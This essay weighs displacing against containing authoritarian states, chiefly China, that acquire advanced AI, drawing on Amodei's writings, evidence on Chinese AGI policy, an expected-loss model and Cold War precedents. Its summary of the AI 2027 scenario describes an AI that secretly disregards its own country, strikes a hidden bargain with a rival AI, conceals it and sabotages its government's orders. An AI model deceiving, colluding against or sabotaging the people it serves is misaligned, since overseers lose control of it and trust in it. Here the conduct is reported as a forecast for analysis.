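# Displacing or limiting authoritarian states that acquire advanced AI

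## The choice between displacing authoritarian governments and limiting them

Politicians, researchers and AI companies disagree about what democracies should do when an authoritarian state acquires advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work. An authoritarian state is one where citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections and the rulers face few independent checks. Such states now rely on many police officers, soldiers, censors and informers, any of whom may refuse an order. A government with advanced AI could watch, police and fight with far fewer of them. It might then become entrenched, meaning that no revolt, coup, split in the elite, succession crisis or outside pressure could remove it.

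Interventionists hold that democracies should displace authoritarian governments before AI entrenches them. They favour regime change, in which outsiders replace a government's rulers or political system, or help others to do so. Advocates of restraint would limit the power of these governments but leave them in place.

### Amodei's essay and Patel's question

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has described both displacing authoritarian governments and limiting them, but has committed himself to only one of these positions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned of the dangers of "powerful AI", which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, uses a computer as a remote worker would, and carries out tasks of days or weeks without supervision. It also runs in millions of copies, each working at perhaps ten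 to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

One defence he proposes is an international taboo on the worst political uses of such AI, including mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He then remarks that one could hold "an even stronger version of this position", in which autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. He writes that the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable, and that AI could likewise lead people to conclude that only democracy offers humanity a good future.

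The two-sentence passage contains no plan of action, but it goes much further than the taboo because it rules out a whole kind of state, not just certain practices. In February 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel read the line about autocracy back to Amodei in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It sounded to Patel like a claim that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) cannot exist as an institution after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks. It also seemed to him to imply that the leading laboratory or country should get to decide which kinds of government the world may have.

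Amodei answered that he had not necessarily been endorsing the view. He holds the weaker position that authoritarian states are a serious worry and that democracies should try to "check them and limit their power". He then explained the interventionist argument more fully than he had in the essay. According to that argument, AI makes authoritarian governments' power reinforce itself until nobody can dislodge them, so the only remedy is to "get rid of them from the beginning". He granted that this has all the problems Patel had named. If someone committed to overthrowing every authoritarian country, those countries would "take a bunch of actions now that could lead to instability", and the overthrow might not be possible anyway.

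He still held one part of the stronger version. He said that most people in the West think democracy is the better system, but do not react to a dictatorship as they would to a genocide. He worries that authoritarianism becomes a more serious problem with AGI, and that this tolerance will no longer be acceptable. He left open how to respond, since the interventionist view may turn out to be right or too extreme. So he does not advocate regime change, though some readers of the essay might suppose he does, but he has not ruled it out.

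The comparison with feudalism supports intervention less than it first appears to. In the interview, Amodei offered it as a reason for hope, because new technology has made forms of government obsolete before. If AI does the same to dictatorship, nobody has to overthrow anything. But the case for early displacement assumes that AI will make dictatorships sturdier, and it is hard to see how both can be true of the same governments at the same time. Patel also objected that the next form of government to become uncompetitive could be democracy, and Amodei conceded that it could go either way. Amodei tried to reconcile sturdier dictatorships with their obsolescence by appealing to public opinion. He hoped that as authoritarianism gets worse, people will fear it more and work harder against it, until dictatorships become "morally obsolete".

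Patel asked Amodei why the United States and China should not both have a country of geniuses. Amodei gave two reasons. Two AI powers might be less stable than two nuclear powers, since each side could believe it had a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight. And if the world were divided in two, one part could end up under a high-tech authoritarian government that is very difficult to displace. He expects AI to spread to everyone eventually. He wants democracies to have the stronger hand when countries negotiate the rules of the new order, but he said explicitly that he does not advocate that they simply declare themselves in charge.

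Patel leaned towards a softer course than either of Amodei's. He said the West chose to engage with authoritarian China in the 1970s and 1980s, and he thinks this was right in retrospect. More than a billion people became much better off, and isolation might not have changed the system, as North Korea suggests. By that reasoning, democracies should also spread the benefits of AI widely. Amodei would sell authoritarian countries the cures that AI develops, but not chips or data centres. Amodei also wondered whether AI could have a "dissolving effect" on authoritarian structures, for instance if every citizen had a model that protected them from surveillance, though he admitted that people once hoped social media would have this effect and it did not.

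Anthropic as a company has also adopted the weaker view. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as the CCP. By September, Amodei had come to think that AI companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. But his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) still lists AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers" among the possible results if companies like his did not build the technology. Amodei has an interest in the matter, because Chinese laboratories compete with Anthropic and Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

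### Aims and means

Words like "stop", "counter" and "contain" cover several different aims. A government may want to stop a rival from building a particular capability, such as AGI or an autonomous drone army. It may want to change the rival's behaviour, so that the rival keeps its AI but gives up certain uses of it. It may want to limit the rival's power, so that the rival can do as it likes at home but stays too weak to impose its will abroad. Or it may want to remove the rival's government.

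Achieving one of these aims may not achieve another. A China without AGI would still be a one-party state. The CCP could change its behaviour by agreeing to keep humans in charge of its weapons and still keep its hold on the country. A democratic government in Beijing might well continue the AI programme it inherited, since it would have its own reasons for wanting a strong AI industry.

The recommendations in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mix these aims, for example, though none of the main recommendations is to remove the Chinese government. The paper recommends that the US government test, in a scenario exercise, when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which concerns a capability. It also recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing on AI, which could change behaviour. Three other recommendations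 bear on relative power: keeping American technology out of China's AI development, countering the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure, and preparing to steal AGI technology if China develops it first.

The distinction is less clear in Amodei's essay. He writes about containing autocracies and limiting their abuses, but he also wants democracies to be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". An agency weakening a regime will do many of the same things, for quite a long time, as one trying to bring it down.

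The means of displacing or limiting a government range from mild to violent. The mildest include foreign broadcasting, such as Radio Free Europe during the Cold War, and software for getting round censorship. Giving dissidents and exiles money, training and secure communications goes a little further. The next step is to put pressure on the state itself through diplomatic isolation, sanctions and export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or other technology to certain countries. In AI, export controls mainly target compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their models. Cyberattacks, sabotage, help for officers planning a coup, and weapons for rebels are more forceful. Air strikes and blockades come next, and the most violent option is invasion followed by occupation, as in Iraq in 2003.

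Interventionists and advocates of restraint disagree about whether the other government should survive. How violent a measure is, however, is a poor guide to whether it is meant to displace a government or limit it. Bombing a data centre is an act of war, but the attacker may be content for the government that owns it to stay in office. A radio station kills nobody, but it may exist solely to bring a government down. An interventionist can therefore oppose every invasion, and an advocate of restraint can accept sabotage.

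### Which governments are at issue

The debate is mostly about China. Amodei puts the CCP at the top of his list of actors who might misuse AI to seize or hold power, because China combines an autocratic government, a working high-tech surveillance state and AI capabilities second only to those of the United States. (Democracies that are strong in AI come second on the list, ahead of every other autocracy.)

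China is closer to the United States in AI models than in hardware. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy*, an opinion piece from the spring of 2026, put the American lead in frontier models at two to three months, where people had once assumed more than a year. China's best models were still some months behind the American frontier in late 2026. These comparisons leave out any models that American laboratories have not released. Amodei wrote in January that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the same year, predicts that Chinese developers will keep lagging in compute for the foreseeable future. China can therefore build very good models but cannot run nearly as many copies of them as the United States can, which matters a great deal for surveillance and war.

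Some other authoritarian states, most obviously the Gulf monarchies, host large data centres but have no companies that build frontier models. American and other foreign firms often build or operate these sites, and Amodei worries that a government could seize one and use the AI inside it for its own ends. He considers this danger much smaller than the one from China, because being able to run a frontier model does not make a state able to develop the next one. He accepts that there are arguments for building in such countries, especially where companies from democracies keep control, but on balance he advises caution when the data centres are very large and legal safeguards are weak.

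States like North Korea, which are more repressive than China but have no significant AI industry, hardly figure in Amodei's ranking. His ranking fits the danger of an autocracy gaining power over other countries better than it fits the danger to the people who live under one. Patel said in the interview that one can imagine a North Korea whose AI is much worse than everyone else's but still good enough to keep the government in power. Such a state could also import what it cannot build, and Amodei himself mentions China's exports of surveillance technology to other autocracies. An interventionist whose main concern is entrenchment would need to target more governments than one who fears conquest.

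### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Much of the urgency in the argument for acting early comes from the idea that Beijing is racing to build AGI and is close to succeeding, which would leave little time. But people disagree about whether Beijing is even trying to build it. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubts that Chinese policymakers are pursuing AGI. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), he found very little about it in policy documents. The 2017 national AI plan mentions AGI once, in passing. The more recent "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, does not refer to it directly, and Xi Jinping did not mention it at a special Politburo study session on AI in 2025. Where the Chinese term for AGI does appear in official texts,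 Chan argues, it usually means "general-purpose AI", as opposed to systems that perform a single task. This distinction is not perfectly clean, because a *People's Daily* article he quotes to support this reading also describes general AI as reasoning in a human-like way. In April he told a US House committee flatly that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

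Chinese company founders talk about AGI differently from officials. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, treats AGI as only a starting point on the way to superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving itself. Chan gives three explanations for why officials do not share this fixation. They are unsure that present methods lead to AGI. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They also do not believe in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can prevail over all rivals and stay ahead, because they expect China to catch up quickly if America reaches AGI first.

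He also names three signs that would show a change of course: a rush to import as many advanced American chips as possible, a state takeover of the big technology companies' data centres, and a turn from open to closed models. In February he saw none of them. The first still seems to be absent, since Brookings reports that Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chip industry even after Washington relaxed its controls. The evidence on open models has become more mixed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says that Chinese laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to close their models. The press was reporting at the time that Beijing might restrict exports of advanced models. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, though *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports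 amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) notes an exemption for technology that developers have already made public.

Two kinds of evidence support the opposite case. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, traces AGI through national and provincial initiatives since 2020 and finds targets linked to it in the AI+ plan. On this reading, breakthroughs and wide adoption are parts of the same policy, but much of the reading depends on the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI. Experts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published CSET's *China's Embodied AI*, examined scientific papers instead and concluded that the Chinese literature supports the country's public claim to be working towards AGI. Those papers are better evidence of Chinese scientists' work than of the Politburo's orders.

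In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (June 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found little sign of an AGI effort directed from the top in China and argued that the story of a race serves Western companies. The Wire China has carried a similar argument that American AI firms invoke the threat of losing to China when they ask for energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector, which is a real gap in his evidence. In January 2025 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, printed a full-page article by two scholars at the National Defense University who treated AGI as a potentially uncontrollable force in war and warned against a surprise attack with it. The article shows that some Chinese military scholars were thinking about AGI, but not that China had a programme to build it.

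By August 2026, CNAS had considered four interpretations of what is happening in China and settled on a middle view, judging the truth to be a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. On this view, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

News from the autumn supports the same conclusion. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, regards AI that improves its own development as a critical path to AGI. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects reactions to the article, including one China specialist's comment that this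 was the strongest language on the subject yet in so authoritative a publication. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion. I would only be guessing at the leadership's views, but the article does show that very powerful AI is now a respectable topic close to the top of the Party.

Whether Beijing is racing to build AGI matters less to the choice between displacement and restraint than the heat of the dispute suggests. If it is not racing, there is less reason to fear a sudden Chinese lead over everyone else, but the fear of entrenchment at home remains, because a government may not need AGI to tighten its grip on its own population. According to VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, Chinese officials want AI in wide domestic use that they can "monitor and steer at every level of their economy". They can pursue that with the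 models they already have.

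## The case for displacing authoritarian governments early

In its strongest form, the interventionist argument has five premises:

1. AI frees rulers from depending on people who can refuse orders.
2. Once a government no longer depends on such people, nobody can remove it.
3. Other countries can still remove it now, but only for a limited time.
4. Permanent totalitarian rule is among the worst outcomes possible.
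5. Early removal can succeed, at a cost smaller than the loss it would prevent.

A critic can resist the conclusion that democracies should act early by rejecting any one of these five premises, or by accepting them all but holding that a less drastic measure, such as denying these governments chips, would prevent entrenchment just as well.

### Support for the premises, and objections

In support of premise 1, Amodei points out that the people who carry out a dictator's orders often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that an autocracy run by AI would have no such limits. The Chinese government seems to want a system like this. Weber (2025) reports in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that the present system is corrupt, costly and labor-intensive, and that the CCP would like to replace it with one in which AI does the work through drones, autonomous vehicles and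 humanoid robots. This is evidence of an ambition rather than of a working system. Critics of premise 1 can add that such a state would still need engineers, and that its rulers would have to trust the AI as they once had to trust the police.

Premise 2 depends on AI stopping opposition before it can organise. Amodei imagines a model that reads billions of conversations, lists everyone who disagrees with the government (including people who have never said so) and finds disloyal groups while they are still small. Armed drones could follow every citizen. A balance of power between countries would not prevent this, because each autocracy could still repress a population that has no powerful AI of its own.

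Sceptics about premise 2 reply that surveillance still has drawbacks for the government using it, even as the technology improves. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, cites the end of China's zero-covid policy. In November 2022 protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, and in early December the government abruptly relaxed its rules. But human officials had enforced the lockdowns, so the episode is weak evidence about a state that no longer needs such officials.

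The support for premise 3 is mostly about chips. Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive while China is still behind in making them. He also fears a runaway lead, because each generation of AI can help design the next. These points concern when China might get advanced AI, not whether anyone could remove its government before then. China already has nuclear weapons and an effective police state, so the time when outsiders could have removed the CCP without intolerable harm may have ended decades ago. Amodei concludes only that, because time is short, democracies should keep the hardware from China. Chan's doubts about a Chinese race to AGI also count against this premise.

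Few people would dispute premise 4, but it depends heavily on the word "permanent". A dictatorship that lasts seventy years harms perhaps three generations, whereas one that never ends harms everyone born under it. Critics can still question how bad those lives would be, since a government made rich by AI might keep its subjects healthy and comfortable while denying them any say in how they are ruled. They can also point out that a nuclear war might be just as irreversible.

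Premise 5 is the most open to objection. An attempt to remove a government may fail, the threat of an attempt may start a war, and a new dictatorship may replace the old one. The problems Amodei acknowledged in his interview with Patel concern this premise.

### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation illustrates how these judgements combine, though nobody has measured any of the numbers in it.

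Let L be the loss from permanent entrenchment and q the probability that entrenchment happens if nobody intervenes. Let s be the chance that an intervention succeeds, w the chance that it causes a great war, W the loss from that war, and C all other costs. If nobody acts, the expected loss is q·L. An intervention that succeeds removes this danger, and one that fails leaves it as it was. So intervening saves s·q·L on average, and it is better than doing nothing only if

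s·q·L > w·W + C

Suppose that q is 0.3, s is 0.2, w is 0.1 and C is zero. The left side is then 0.06 L and the right side is 0.1 W, so intervention is better only if W is below 0.6 L. Someone who accepts these figures and still wants to intervene must believe that a great war would be less than 60 per cent as bad as permanent entrenchment. Changing one input at a time moves that limit a long way:

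| Change | Intervention is better only if |
|---|---|
| No change | W is below 0.6 L |
| q falls to 0.1 | W is below 0.2 L |
| s rises to 0.5 | W is below 1.5 L |
| w falls to 0.02 | W is below 3 L |
| w rises to 0.3 | W is below 0.2 L |
| C rises to 0.03 L | W is below 0.3 L |
| C rises to 0.06 L | never |

Doubts about premises 1 and 2 lower q, and doubts about premise 5 lower s or raise w, W and C. An interventionist cannot necessarily offset these doubts by counting every future generation, which makes L enormous, because a great war could also destroy humanity's future, and W would then grow along with L. If W equals L and C is zero, the condition reduces to s·q > w. With the starting figures, the attempt has a 6 per cent chance of preventing entrenchment and a 10 per cent chance of causing the war, so it does not meet the condition however large L is.

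The simple version also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond the war and the other costs. In practice a government that survived a foreign plot would have both a reason and an excuse to arrest its opponents and hurry its AI programme. Call the probability of entrenchment after a failed attempt q′. The condition becomes

[q − (1 − s)·q′]·L > w·W + C

If failure raises the probability of entrenchment from 0.3 to 0.35, W must be below 0.2 L. With a one-in-five chance of success, the benefit disappears if failure raises the probability by a quarter, to 0.375. At 0.4, the overall chance of entrenchment is 32 per cent with the intervention and 30 per cent without it, so intervening is a mistake even if it carries no risk of war.

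Success may also be incomplete, because the new government could itself become entrenched. If the chance of that is 0.1, the original limit of 0.6 L falls to 0.4 L.

Premise 3 matters because the comparison so far has been between acting now and never acting, and democracies could also act later. Suppose they could wait until they knew whether entrenchment was coming, but a late attempt would have only a 0.1 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of causing war. They would need to act in only 30 per cent of cases, for an expected gain of 0.03 L and an expected war loss of 0.03 W. Acting now would then be better than waiting only if W were below about 0.43 L. If a late attempt had no chance of success, waiting would gain nothing and the limit would return to 0.6 L. An interventionist therefore has to show that the opportunity is closing fast and that nobody will get a clear warning before it has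 closed.

### Positions close to intervention

Amodei described the full position without adopting it. Some other writers come close to it but stop short. In 2024 Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first administration, and Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the US House committee on China, published *No Substitute for Victory* in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the United States should win its competition with China instead of managing it. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* called the essay the loudest argument of its kind yet in "respectable circles" and said that to many readers the victory it described looked a lot like regime change.

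For Pottinger and Gallagher, victory meant that China's rulers would give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that the Chinese people would explore forms of government that do not rely on repression. They wanted a China "free from communist dictatorship", and called one that politically resembles Taiwan "the only workable destination". But they wrote that they were not calling for forcible regime change, subversion or war.

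*What Does America Want from China?*, a reply to critics, explains the difference. It takes its main idea from Richard Pipes, a historian who advised Ronald Reagan on Soviet policy. Pipes held that the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only when it failed and began to worry about its ability to govern. By the same reasoning, it argues, Washington should do nothing to strengthen the CCP or give it time to escape its economic troubles. The paper also takes the phrase "letting Communism subvert itself" from Pipes.

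Pottinger and Gallagher want the CCP's rule to end, but they expect the Chinese themselves to end it. They base their reply on how Beijing behaves abroad, not on entrenchment through AI. Their reply also fits poorly with premise 2, because a government that AI has made impossible to remove will not subvert itself, however badly its economy does. Someone who accepts premise 2 would need Pottinger and Gallagher's pressure to work before advanced AI arrives, and they give no reason to expect it to work that fast.

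Their critics mostly attacked premise 5. Rush Doshi, who had just left Joe Biden's National Security Council, wrote that an explicit policy of ending CCP rule would make the rivalry a matter of survival for China's leaders and leave them little reason for restraint. He also doubted that a better government would follow, since the end of communist rule in Russia eventually led to Vladimir Putin. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, both former State Department officials, expected a nationalist reaction that would strengthen the leadership at home. The former CIA analyst Paul Heer thought the whole diagnosis was wrong because Beijing wants influence in a world of several powers and has no plan to impose its system on everyone. Heer's objection weakens the fear of conquest, but it doesn't address what happens to people inside China.

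*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, goes further than Pottinger and Gallagher, but as a forecast rather than a recommendation. In one of its two endings, called "slowdown", an American company pauses to make its AI trustworthy and then regains its lead over a Chinese rival. In February 2028 the AI sets out three strategies for the US president. The country can hold back and lose the race, agree a compromise with China, or race until it can crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". The president chooses the third, although the AI warns that China might go to war to prevent it, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

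China's own AI, which secretly cares nothing for China, privately agrees to let the Americans do more or less what they like on Earth, including overthrowing the Chinese government. In return, the American AI promises it a share of the resources in space. The two AIs hide this bargain behind a peace treaty that both countries welcome. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the CCP's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and democratic elections follow. Similar things happen in other countries, and most of the world joins a federal government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

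An appendix calls the scenario a forecast, "not a recommendation", and disclaims endorsement of many of the actions in it. The scenario cannot show that such a coup is feasible, but it exposes two weak points in the interventionist case. First, China's rulers fall because they handed their security to machines, which is the most extreme form of the objection to premise 1. Second, the Americans remove them after superintelligence arrives, by which time, under premise 3, the opportunity should have closed. The best opportunity for the leading country might therefore come late. Another appendix raises the question of who would control the winner, since an AI that could organise a bloodless coup in Beijing could also help a small committee in Washington keep power permanently.

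*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, compares superintelligence to the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s. The first country to get the weapon must use its advantage or lose it, and a country about to fall behind must surrender or try something desperate. Alexander notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union in 1947. He thinks von Neumann's logic was sound, though the act would have been monstrous, and suggests that superintelligence might allow a "bloodless regime change" instead.

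### Confronting Moscow before it had the bomb, 1945–1949

The closest precedent for the interventionist argument is the period between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had atomic weapons and the Soviet Union was widely expected to build them too. A surprising advocate of confronting the Soviet Union was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War.

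Scholars still disagree about what Russell proposed. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes a call to attack the Soviet Union outright from a threat to attack it unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He also thinks it matters morally whether the person making the threat expects it to work. On his reading, Russell never called for an outright attack. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly favoured the threat and expected Moscow to give way.

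Russell proposed that the United States lead a confederation of countries that would have overwhelming armed force and grow into a world government. The Soviet Union would be free to join. If it still refused after time for reflection, he wrote in October 1945, "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told an audience in London that the alliance could offer Russia a choice between joining and war, and that he was inclined to think Russia would acquiesce.

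Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy. In March he still advocated the threat but did not say whether he thought it would work. In May he wrote in a private letter that "Communism must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Perkins regards this letter as the only place where Russell recommended the threat while expecting a refusal. Russell later denied having supported preventive war. But when the BBC asked him about it in 1959, he answered, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

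The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that a threat like Russell's hardly differs from a call for war, because it required Moscow to give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that Moscow would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its socialism. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, likewise argues that Russell wanted to prevent war and was not set on overthrowing the Communist regime at any cost. Apart from the letter of May 1948, the evidence supports Perkins and Blitz. But Russell told the BBC in the same interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called", so he knew the policy might end in war.

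Russell therefore agrees only in part with today's interventionists. He accepted something like premise 3, since he believed the West had only a few years to act, but not premise 2. In a talk in November 1948, he said that the Soviet dictatorship was certain to fall eventually. He feared that a nuclear arms race would end in a far more destructive war, and he wanted to risk a short war early to avoid that one. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed inviting the Russians and, if they refused, building it without them while leaving them free to join later.

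Some American officers and officials went further than Russell. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1947 report in which the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its definition of aggression, so that its forces could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked those paragraphs for the president and agreed that he should consider the change. In August 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, said he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week, and the air force removed him from his post.

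Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile attributes this to the American ideal of not throwing the first punch and to uncertainty about what would justify an attack. Hostile declarations from Moscow did not obviously justify one. Harry Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

Military studies also gave reasons for caution. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind its government. Other studies found that the Red Army could overrun much of Western Europe. By 1950 an attack also risked retaliation. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) guessed that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 60 bombs, and noted that American bombers could destroy the factories but had little chance of finding bombs already made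 and hidden.

The United States chose to build up its strength instead. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy paper of April 1950, listed war as one of four possible courses and favoured a rapid political, economic and military build-up by the non-communist world. This was meant to lead the Kremlin, in time, to accommodate itself to the new conditions, withdraw and change its policies drastically. *NSC 68* also ruled out anything like Russell's ultimatum, stating that the United States was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to force an agreement.

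Later events give advocates of restraint considerable support. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but the superpowers did not go to war with each other, and in 1991 the Communist Party lost power without a foreign attack. An American war in 1948 would have killed enormous numbers of people to prevent a catastrophe that never happened. Russell also changed his mind. Blitz records that by the 1950s Russell saw the arms race between the superpowers as the main obstacle to peace, and by the mid-1960s he thought it was the United States. His earlier view of the Soviet Union had done little harm by then, because nobody had acted on it.

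Interventionists can answer that the world was lucky, since one good outcome does not show that the risk was small. ChinaTalk mentions the Able Archer scare of 1983 as a moment when Reagan's pressure on Moscow brought the two sides close to nuclear war. Their better answer is that the Soviet system ended because Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to dismantle much of it and few officials or soldiers would fight to save it. Xi Jinping has complained that when the Soviet party fell, "Nobody came out to resist." If premise 1 is right, a government with advanced AI would not need anyone to defend it.

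## The case for limiting their power and accepting their existence

Advocates of restraint agree that an authoritarian government with advanced AI would be dangerous, but they would not try to remove it. Some want democracies to stay well ahead of it in AI. Others care more about keeping an AI race from ending in war than about who leads it. Still others would keep trading with authoritarian countries so that people there share in the benefits of AI. The historical model for restraint is containment, the American policy of resisting Soviet expansion while leaving the Soviet government in power.

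### Containment, rollback and Project Solarium

George Kennan, the diplomat who formulated containment in the late 1940s, expected Soviet power to break up or mellow if the West held it in check for long enough. The rival policy, rollback, meant removing communist governments from countries they already ruled. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower had experts compare the two in an exercise called Project Solarium.

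Three task forces worked for six weeks that summer at the National War College. According to *Solarium at 70*, a National Defense University monograph, Eisenhower assigned each a position to analyse, so the members were not necessarily arguing for their own opinions. Kennan chaired Task Force A, which rejected a general war. SLDinfo's *A New Project Solarium* (2011) describes the group's proposal as a campaign of diplomatic, economic and political initiatives, with military force at most in a supporting role. Another task force proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening massive retaliation if Moscow crossed it.

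The rollback team accepted a substantial risk of general war. It complained that containment was too passive, had no clear end and might lead Soviet leaders to think they could intimidate a frightened United States. Pottinger and Gallagher make much the same complaint about merely managing the competition with China.

Eisenhower chose containment over rollback, and although containment accepted the Soviet government's existence, it was not a mild policy. In October 1953 the National Security Council adopted NSC 162/2, which relied on an atomic strike force to deter the Soviet Union at a cost the country could sustain. The American arsenal grew from one thousand atomic weapons that year to more than eighteen thousand by the time Eisenhower left office in 1961, according to the National Park Service.

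Eisenhower did not extend the same tolerance to weaker governments. In August 1953, between the Solarium presentations and the final policy paper, the CIA helped overthrow the prime minister of Iran. Eisenhower was much more careful in Eastern Europe, where Soviet troops were stationed. When Hungarians rose against communist rule in 1956, Soviet troops crushed the uprising and the United States did not intervene. His caution avoided a war with the Soviet Union but left Hungarians under communist rule.

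### Limiting autocracies through a lead in AI

Amodei proposed a modern version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to believe that AI would inherently advance democracy or peace, since it is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, both major tools of autocrats. He therefore suggested an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

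The coalition's lead would give it military superiority as a stick and the benefits of powerful AI as a carrot. It would offer to share those benefits with more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The worst adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they too were better off giving up competition with the democracies in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe.

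The entente strategy is restrained in its means but more ambitious in its aims. Amodei wrote of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep their advantage permanently, and he thought that free information and AI tools for citizens might then gradually move autocracies towards democracy. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so a reader in Beijing could reasonably see the entente as a slow form of displacement.

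Amodei's essay of January 2026 turns the general strategy into five defences:

1. Democracies should sell the CCP no chips, chip-making tools or data centres. Amodei calls this perhaps the most important single action available.
2. They should use AI to defend themselves and to help other democracies under attack, such as Ukraine and Taiwan.
3. They should limit their own governments. His rule is to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and wants strict oversight of autonomous weapons so that a handful of people cannot run a drone army alone.
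4. They should build the international taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism, and in some cases treat its worst practices as crimes against humanity.
5. The public and governments should watch AI companies closely, including their links with the state. Companies could also promise publicly not to do certain things, such as stockpiling military hardware.

He gives reasons why democracies could not rely on nuclear weapons alone to deter an AI-armed autocracy. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect a launch. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without a nuclear response ever making sense. Technical defences against drones and cyberattacks might work, but he thinks that only a country with comparably powerful AI could build them, and that safety therefore depends on the balance of power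 in AI.

Anthropic's policy paper from May 2026 calls for a lead over China of 12 to 24 months and describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. When an American laboratory makes a big advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to set rules for AI, and the United States has more leverage with Beijing on AI governance, trade and other matters.

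In the second version, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, because they use smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). China adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than America does. It also sells cheaper systems that are good enough for much of the world, which gives the CCP influence over the countries that depend on them.

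Anthropic asks for stricter controls on chips and chip-making tools, measures against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. All three would help its business by weakening its Chinese competitors, protecting its models or enlarging its market abroad. The argument may still be right, but the company left out a scenario in which an American lead frightens Beijing into a crisis and one in which two roughly equal powers coexist without disaster.

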